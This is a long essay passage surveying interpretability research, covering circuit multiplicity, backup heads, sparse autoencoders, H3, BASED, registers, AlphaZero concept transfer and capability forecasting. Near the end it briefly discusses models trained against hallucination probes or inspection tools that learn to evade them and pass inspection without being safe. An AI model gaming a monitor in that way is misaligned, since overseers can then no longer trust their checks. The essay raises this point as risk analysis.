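The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in it and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They also counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

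They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for where the network might carry out their steps. An algorithm passed if changing one of its steps always had the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. This is one of the strictest tests in the field, yet both algorithms passed it perfectly, and the search found 159 different ways in total to match their steps to parts of the network.

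The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logical tasks at once had fewer interpretations, which is mildly encouraging because language models learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

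These totals overstate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations, and someone who wants to know how a network computes XOR may not care which neurons it uses. Méloux and colleagues also accept that the problem might be smaller in large language models, but say anyone who believes this has to show why. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally simple and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject another explanation.

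### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The best reply comes from a study of language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They ran the same circuit search on common words, rare words and words in between, three times each, and got 75 circuits.

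The circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but they usually worked on common words too. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words made no reliable difference. The researchers conclude that the models use one mechanism for both, and that the circuits looked different because the search had sampled from many interchangeable versions of it.

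They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another. The tests found two mechanisms in these models. However, they looked only at connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences in the features inside a component.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a much less reassuring result by varying the method instead of the words. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind the task in which the model has to work out that John gave a drink to Mary. The search was run with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the task happens and how many components it involves.

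Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the task in many components in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in a few components in the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by whether they were mainly in the early, middle or late layers, they still differed 27% of the time. Sets of randomly chosen connections would have differed 38% of the time.

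Both studies may be right, because rewording the prompts may not change the mechanism, while changing the method changes what counts as part of it. Mahale tested only one old model on one task, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller in other models and tasks. But the result is a good reason to distrust claims that two models work differently when researchers have searched each model for a circuit only once, or with different settings.

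### When other parts take over

Ablation can also underestimate how much a part does. Suppose one attention head adds 6 points to the score of the right answer, and a backup head adds 4 points, but only if the first head is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by 2 points, and ablating the backup doesn't change it. Both heads look unimportant, but ablating them together lowers the score by 6 points.

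Models do contain such backups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites work on the Mary-and-John task that found backup heads, which took over when researchers ablated the main ones. Other work found a "Hydra effect", in which later layers partly made up for missing earlier ones. The small arithmetic models that Quirke and colleagues studied behaved similarly.

Backups also help explain why one behaviour can have many circuits. If either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, a search that removes connections one at a time can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that small changes in the input can affect which one is removed.

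The obvious response is to ablate parts together as well as one by one. Cammarata's disputed essay reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The model has to think of Simba, the hero, before it can name Scar, his enemy. Yavuz followed up with similar two-step questions on smaller models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and tried all 4,096 combinations of them, replacing their activations with ones from a question about the first step alone.

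Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. But fewer than 12 replacements were usually enough. On the *Lion King* question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. On 17 of the 28 questions, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. So "the *Lion King* neurons" may be just one of several groups that would have worked as well.

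Yavuz also found a case in which ablation overestimated what neurons do. When a small Qwen model chose between two possible capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, and swapping in their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The model needed these neurons to be active, as the games needed the chip's clock, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular city.

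Researchers can guard against both errors by ablating possible backups together and by replacing activations with those from other prompts instead of zeros. Each attention head also adds its output to a shared vector, so researchers can measure what a head contributes before a backup replaces it. They can't try every combination in a large group, because 12 neurons have 4,096 combinations and 40 have about a trillion.

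### Features from a network that knows nothing

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder by how easily its features can be described. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked what this score would be for a model that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations.

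As in OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL, a language model described each feature. The score measured how well that model could then use the description to tell whether the words marked in new passages activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's. The scores did fall almost to chance, as they should have, when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

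The features of a random network are easy to describe because most respond to a single word or piece of a word. One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, the name of a lighting company and Tony Stark. Another responded to "Christian" in Hans Christian Andersen and in a passage about church leaders. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word similarly each time, and a sparse autoencoder can detect that regularity.

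Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words each sparse autoencoder feature responds to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. For example, one feature in the middle of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. In the random models, features responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Earlier work with chess-playing transformers had also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

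A trained model and its random copy differ in ability about as much as two models of the same design can, yet their average scores for describable features are nearly the same. Such a score therefore can't explain much smaller gaps in capability. This comparison is also easy to run, and other measures distinguish the two models better, such as Dravid and colleagues' count of matching neurons.

### Looking for organs instead of cells

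If researchers struggled to understand the chip because they studied transistors and missed the modules, the remedy is to look for something like modules in neural networks. Chris Olah, who studied the car circuit with Cammarata, proposed this in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He compared most work on circuits to studying tiny veins, and asked whether a network also has anything like a heart or a respiratory system.

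He describes one kind of larger structure, a family of features that differ in only one or two respects. Image models have families of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles or sizes, and the connections between families follow the same pattern. Someone who understands one member and the rule that generates the others understands the whole family. Some language models have neurons for a given word in a given language, and these could be a family that varies by word and by language.

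Related features may also group into regions of a model. When researchers split an image model into separate branches, related neurons ended up in the same branch during training. A small follow-up found signs of the same grouping in the weights of a model without branches. The pattern was weaker in later layers, which Olah attributes to superposition. If Cammarata is right about superposition, it is a smaller obstacle to finding these regions than Olah thought.

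Olah's idea most relevant to capability gaps is a map of which circuits depend on which others. If researchers knew how much room each circuit takes up, how much it reduces the loss and which circuits must form first, they might be able to explain both the order in which a model learns things and why larger models do better. His main example is induction heads, since a visible bump appears in the loss curve when they form. He calls all of this extremely speculative.

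Researchers have since found some structure of this kind in language models. The global workspace in Claude is the closest thing to an organ, because many tasks depend on it. Goodfire's addition module looks like a family of features, since its circles differ only in how often they repeat. Evidence that language models learn component tasks first fits a map of dependencies. But these findings come from different models, and nobody has combined them into a map of even one large model.

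The workspace's discoverers started from a theory of the brain, which is closer to what Jonas and Kording recommended. They didn't find it by assembling well-understood circuits, which is how Olah expected larger structure to emerge.

Olah had a good reason to distrust starting from a theory. In an image model, the layer just before the first dog detector already contains features for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe that combines these features will detect dogs, so a researcher who expects to find a dog detector in that layer will seem to have found one. Starting from a theory is therefore safe only if researchers also check it against the underlying circuits, which they have only partly done for the workspace.

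### What a finding about parts has to add

Before researchers can attribute a capability gap to a group of neurons that appears in the stronger model but has no counterpart in the weaker one, they need to know how much equally capable models differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting weights. All six were about 99% accurate on the Mary-and-John task, but GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for it and each of the others needed two. A researcher who had compared GPT-2 small with only one of the others might have mistaken the third head for a source of skill.

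Researchers also have to show that the weaker model doesn't do the same job with different parts. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that parts of different models must at least have the same function to count as a match.

The **removal** test needs the precautions against backups and misleading zeros. It also needs a weaker machine to compare with the damaged one, which Jonas and Kording's experiment lacked.

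Labels help least when researchers try to add the ability to the weaker model. Someone with a label for every transistor couldn't build an adder from the labels alone, because they don't show how to connect the transistors. Jonas and Kording mention a relevant standard for brains, that we understand a region when we can replace it with an artificial part that does the same job. To close a capability gap, researchers would put the artificial part into the weaker model, and it would work only if they had understood how it connects to the rest.

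Prediction can help to choose between competing explanations only where they disagree. If two explanations of how a network computes XOR always predict the same answers, testing its answers can't distinguish them. But if they place the computation in different neurons, they may predict different mistakes after damage, or different results in a new model that has only one of those sets of neurons. If no such test separates them, either explanation is good enough to forecast which of two models is better, and the choice matters only to someone who wants to repair or transplant the mechanism.

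## Has knowledge of internals helped anyone build or predict a more capable model?

Someone who knows what makes one model better than another should be able to build that advantage into a new model, or predict which of two new models will have it. A lucky guess can also produce a better model, so it matters whether the discovery came before the improvement and what else changed at the same time.

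Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, defends his field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He says that the discovery of induction heads led to two language-model designs, H3 and BASED, and that the discovery of "register tokens" improved image models.

### From induction heads to H3

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model is cheaper because it keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at every token. In simplified form:

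*s*ₜ = *Fs*ₜ₋₁ + *Gu*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *Hs*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ is the input at position *t*, *s*ₜ is the state and *y*ₜ is the output. The model learns the matrices *F*, *G* and *H* and uses the same ones at every position. In 2022 such models did well on audio but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) drew on Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and gave small models two tasks based on what those heads do. In the first, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then saw "a" and had to answer 2. A two-layer transformer scored 100% on both. Two existing state-space models scored 36% and 7% on the first task, where guessing gives 5%, and 86% and 78% on the second, where guessing gives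 25%.

The researchers concluded that state-space models were bad at remembering a token that followed a particular event and at comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed the H3 layer to do both. One part holds the most recent tokens, and another can hold a value for the rest of the text. Multiplication between the parts acts as a gate. Given the pair "a 3", the layer stores the 3 because "a" came just before it, and outputs it when "a" appears again.

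H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. Fu and colleagues then trained several designs with about 125 million parameters on the same amount of web text:

| Design | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | Does not apply |

The discovery about induction heads clearly came before H3, which closed most of the gap with the transformer. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the two tasks on its own, also beat the transformer once it had two attention layers, and H3's lead over it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. Beating the transformer is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

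Fu and colleagues also did not look inside the state-space models that failed. They used other researchers' work on the internals of transformers to choose which abilities to test, and they tested those abilities through the models' behavior.

The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3 as the first state-space design to close most of the gap. It says the remaining limitation is H3's fixed update rule, which treats every token alike.

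### BASED and the cost of memory

H3 did much worse in a later comparison. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens. At about 360 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 10.6, compared with 8.4 for an improved transformer. On one test of finding information in documents, H3 scored 0.6% and the transformer scored 58%. The original tasks had required only a single recall from 20 or 30 symbols, so a perfect score did not show that H3 could keep track of many facts at once.

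Arora and colleagues used a harder task, with up to 256 pairs in a sequence and many questions about them. Within each design, models with a larger state almost always recalled more. The researchers also proved that, to do this task perfectly, a model that reads a text once from beginning to end needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the text's length. If each of 256 keys can have any of 1,024 values, the values alone contain 2,560 bits, and a model with a smaller state has to lose some of them. A transformer avoids this problem by keeping a record of every token, which takes more memory as the text gets longer.

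Their own design, BASED, combines a cheap approximation of attention over the whole text with exact attention over a short window, for example the last 64 tokens. With about 1.3 billion parameters, it compared as follows with a transformer and with Mamba, a leading state-space model:

| | Transformer | BASED | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Finding information, SWDE | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
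| Finding information, FDA | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Questions about a passage, SQuAD | 36.2 | 30.5 | 28.2 |

BASED beat Mamba by an average of about 6 points on the three recall tests, and it could generate text up to 24 times as fast as a transformer with well-optimised attention. But it was still far behind the transformer on recall, so it improved on efficient models like Mamba without being more capable than the models developers already had.

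The work on BASED explains a capability gap between designs by a specific internal difference, the size of the state. Recall rises and falls as researchers change that size. But the explanation came from an artificial task and a proof, so knowledge of induction heads was only partly responsible for it.

### Scratch space in image models

Register tokens are a clearer case of researchers looking inside a model and then improving it. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examines a problem with DINOv2, an image model from Meta. DINOv2 was good at tasks such as estimating depth, but it did surprisingly badly with an object-finding method that had worked well with its predecessor, DINO.

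The researchers found that about 2% of DINOv2's tokens had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers were mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after the first third of training.

A probe could identify a patch's position in the picture 42% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 23% of the time from an outlier. Another probe could identify the type of aircraft in a picture 17% of the time from a single ordinary token and 79% of the time from a single outlier. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models were using the tokens of uninformative patches to hold information about the whole picture, and losing local detail in the process.

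They therefore gave the model a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches in all three kinds of model they tried:

| Model | Classification, before and after | Finding objects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3%, 84.8% | 35.3, 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7%, 84.7% | 11.7, 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2%, 78.1% | 38.8, 37.1 |

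Two models became much better at finding objects, while their classification hardly changed. OpenCLIP became slightly worse at finding objects even though its outliers had also disappeared, so outliers can't fully explain the results in every model. Other researchers had already used extra tokens for translation in 2020, and the analysis of DINOv2 showed where else they would help.

Registers are still in use, but the original explanation of why they help has held up less well. *ViT-5* (2026), a newer design for image models, includes four registers by default. But *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) added a register to a trained model without retraining it, and found that one register gave most of the benefit of several. It suggests that registers may mainly give the model somewhere to put large activations, rather than help it process information about the whole image.

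### Intentional design

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology, wants to use it throughout training. In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath calls this "intentional design". Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what each example would teach the model and choose what it learns.

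His illustration is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, researchers compute the gradient, the direction in which training would push the model's activations. They measure how closely the gradient lines up with each feature of a sparse autoencoder and weight the result by how active the feature is. In Goodfire's example, the features include pirate speech, arithmetic, encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

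Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work, because the model learns pirate speech another way. McGrath says other algorithms can prevent this, but the essay does not describe them in detail.

McGrath's main result is about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire used a hallucination probe to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way might learn to evade the probe, so the company ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. McGrath reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model.

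The essay gives no figures for any of this and refers readers to a forthcoming paper. Fewer hallucinations would not necessarily mean a more capable model, since a model can also avoid false statements by answering fewer questions. McGrath himself says the current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

Another approach is to make a model interpretable from the start. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, says such models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, and the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained fit this pattern. But in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Adebayo (2026) reports that Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, competes with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and that its representations become easier to interpret with scale. This is the developer's own assessment, and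 even if it is right, the model's efficiency may not come from its interpretability.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If researchers can extract what makes a system strong, they might be able to pass it on to people as well as to other models. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including McGrath, who wrote Goodfire's essay, tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that had learned by playing against itself.

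They started from a capability gap, choosing positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction *v* in its activations such that

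*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ are the activations along the chosen line and *z*⁻ those along a worse one. Among the directions that satisfied this, they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, so that it depended on few neurons. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.)

The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they removed concepts that human games represented as well as AlphaZero's own games did. The weaker network learned much more from the examples than from randomly chosen positions with the best moves marked. A short course of examples improved its play on new positions of the same type as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play did.

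Next came four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

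In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it there in two moves, first attacking from another square to provoke a pawn move. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They point out that it had only four players, that the two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, adds that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move the second time but then chose another.

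A bigger problem is that no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without the concepts. The grandmasters saw only positions and solutions, not the directions in AlphaZero's activations, and strong players may learn something from any good set of AlphaZero's games. The experiment with the weaker network included such a comparison, so it is better evidence that looking inside AlphaZero helped. Neither experiment measured whether the learner became better at chess overall.

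### Trial, error and steam engines

Sceptics answer that AI has advanced through scale, better data, new training methods and new designs, and that interpretability played little visible part. Developers mostly find out what works by trying it, and their spending supports the sceptics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments now cost developers more than the final training run.

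Potts thinks this is unfair. He argues that every major innovation came from careful, even if informal, analysis of how networks learn and behave. He gives the example of how transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the flaws in the early method and found other methods that helped make very long inputs possible. But if all such study counts as interpretability, almost any improvement could be credited to it. This makes the claim much easier to defend, and it no longer shows that knowledge of mechanisms in particular was useful.

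Potts also answers Sutton's warning that general methods eventually beat designs with human knowledge built in. He says that analysis can show where a model is failing without requiring anyone to build knowledge into it. Registers fit this well, because the designers only added empty space, and the model learned how to use it in training. H3 fits less well, because its layer has a solution to two particular tasks built in.

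In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball compares AI with steam engines, which worked long before anyone understood why. Thomas Newcomen built a practical engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the work that led to thermodynamics only in 1824. So a technology can become very powerful without a theory. But the theory was useful when it came. It showed that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction

1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

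of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and releases heat at 20°C can't exceed 21%, so engineers who want a higher limit need hotter steam.

Interpretability's achievements so far are closer to James Watt's improvement of the steam engine in the 1760s. Watt noticed that Newcomen's engine wasted heat by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke, so he moved the cooling to a separate chamber. He found a specific fault and fixed it without a general theory, much as Darcet and colleagues did with registers.

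The comparison also gives little support to the idea that researchers must understand every part. Thermodynamics describes all heat engines with a few quantities, so it is closer to the "learning mechanics" that Simon and colleagues hope for than to a map of circuits. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* instead compares interpretability to the microscope, whose main contribution was the biology it made possible. On that view, better training methods would come later, from discoveries nobody can yet name, so the claim is hard to test now.

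### What small models can forecast

Developers can forecast some things about a large model without looking inside any model. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to forecast the loss of models with up to 268 million. This worked only after they had tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each training step. With 4 combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

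Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. The search is still practical, because one training run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

As a test, the researchers asked whether a transformer should rescale its activations before each component or after it. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Experiments on models with at most 134 million parameters also favoured "before", but the forecast for much larger models depended on an assumption about the loss. When the researchers let each design's loss level off at its own value, they forecast that "after" would eventually do better, at sizes far beyond any they had tested. When they assumed that both level off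 at the same value, "before" stayed ahead. Small errors in estimating that final level cause large errors in forecasts far beyond the data.

Predicting a model's loss is also different from predicting its abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They avoid this problem by relying on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. A developer can then choose the design with the lower loss without knowing which abilities it will bring. They warn that this no longer works when the training data changes.

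Lourie and colleagues assumed that a model's loss predicts how well it does on a task, and they checked this on easier tasks that very small models can partly do. The results for BASED and Mamba suggest that the assumption can fail even when the data stays the same. The two models learned from the same tokens and had almost the same perplexity, 7.43 and 7.48, but BASED scored nearly twice as high on one recall test. Knowing how each model stores earlier text gave a reason to expect a difference in recall, which their losses alone would not have predicted.

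### What internal measures can forecast

Researchers might also be able to use internal measures to predict when an ability is about to appear. Barez and colleagues describe two cases besides modular addition. In one, attention circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was barely improving, and its knowledge then improved rapidly. In the other, attention patterns that track grammar appeared before a model did better on a grammar test.

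Almost all such evidence is retrospective because researchers need to study the finished mechanism before they know what to measure, as with modular addition. The local learning coefficient can be measured without knowing the mechanism, but researchers have so far matched its changes to known events after training and have not yet used it to predict an event beforehand. An ability may also appear at a different time in another training run, although Barez and colleagues cite work in which most runs of the same model developed similarly.

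Researchers have forecast models' abilities, but they relied on the models' behaviour. In one method, they give small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measure how this shift depends on the amount of extra training, and can then forecast whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method does not identify what changes inside the model.

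Internal measures have done better at forecasting a model's character. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. Before further training begins, researchers can use it to pick out data that would strengthen the trait. In principle, this method isn't limited to character traits. To forecast skill at long division, researchers would need a direction that corresponds to being good at it, not just one that is active whenever the model does long division.

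### Would this knowledge speed up AI?

Anyone who could explain exactly why one model is better than another could use that explanation to build an even better one. Some people who worry about advanced AI therefore fear that interpretability will speed up its development. They worry especially about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors.

Some of the field's supporters want the kind of success that would justify this worry. Potts urges researchers to look for methods that lead directly from analysis to better models. McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn from far fewer examples and get much more out of the same computation. Even a method that only saves money could matter, since a developer can spend the savings on a larger model.

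McGrath replies that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence. He says the company wants to learn from specialised scientific models. He adds that it also wants to speed up the development of methods for making AI share human values, because others seem to be racing towards superintelligence. These are one company's intentions, and other developers can use whatever it publishes for their own purposes.

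The record so far is more reassuring than the company's promise, because the documented gains are mostly more efficient designs or improvements on particular tasks, and developers would have made most of their progress without them. Small-scale experiments can also speed up research without explaining a model's internals, so giving up interpretability would not remove the pressure for faster progress. But the record is reassuring only because interpretability has achieved little, and it would be less so if researchers learned to move abilities from one model to another.

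Using interpretability in training could also make oversight harder. If developers train a model with the same tools they later use to inspect it, the model may pass the inspection without being safe. McGrath accepts that this is a real problem and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. He concedes that the two sets may share assumptions, so both could miss the same fault.

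Developers could try to keep the safety benefits while withholding methods that mainly make models more capable. That would be difficult with intentional design, because the same step that stops a model from learning to talk like a pirate also focuses its training on the arithmetic.
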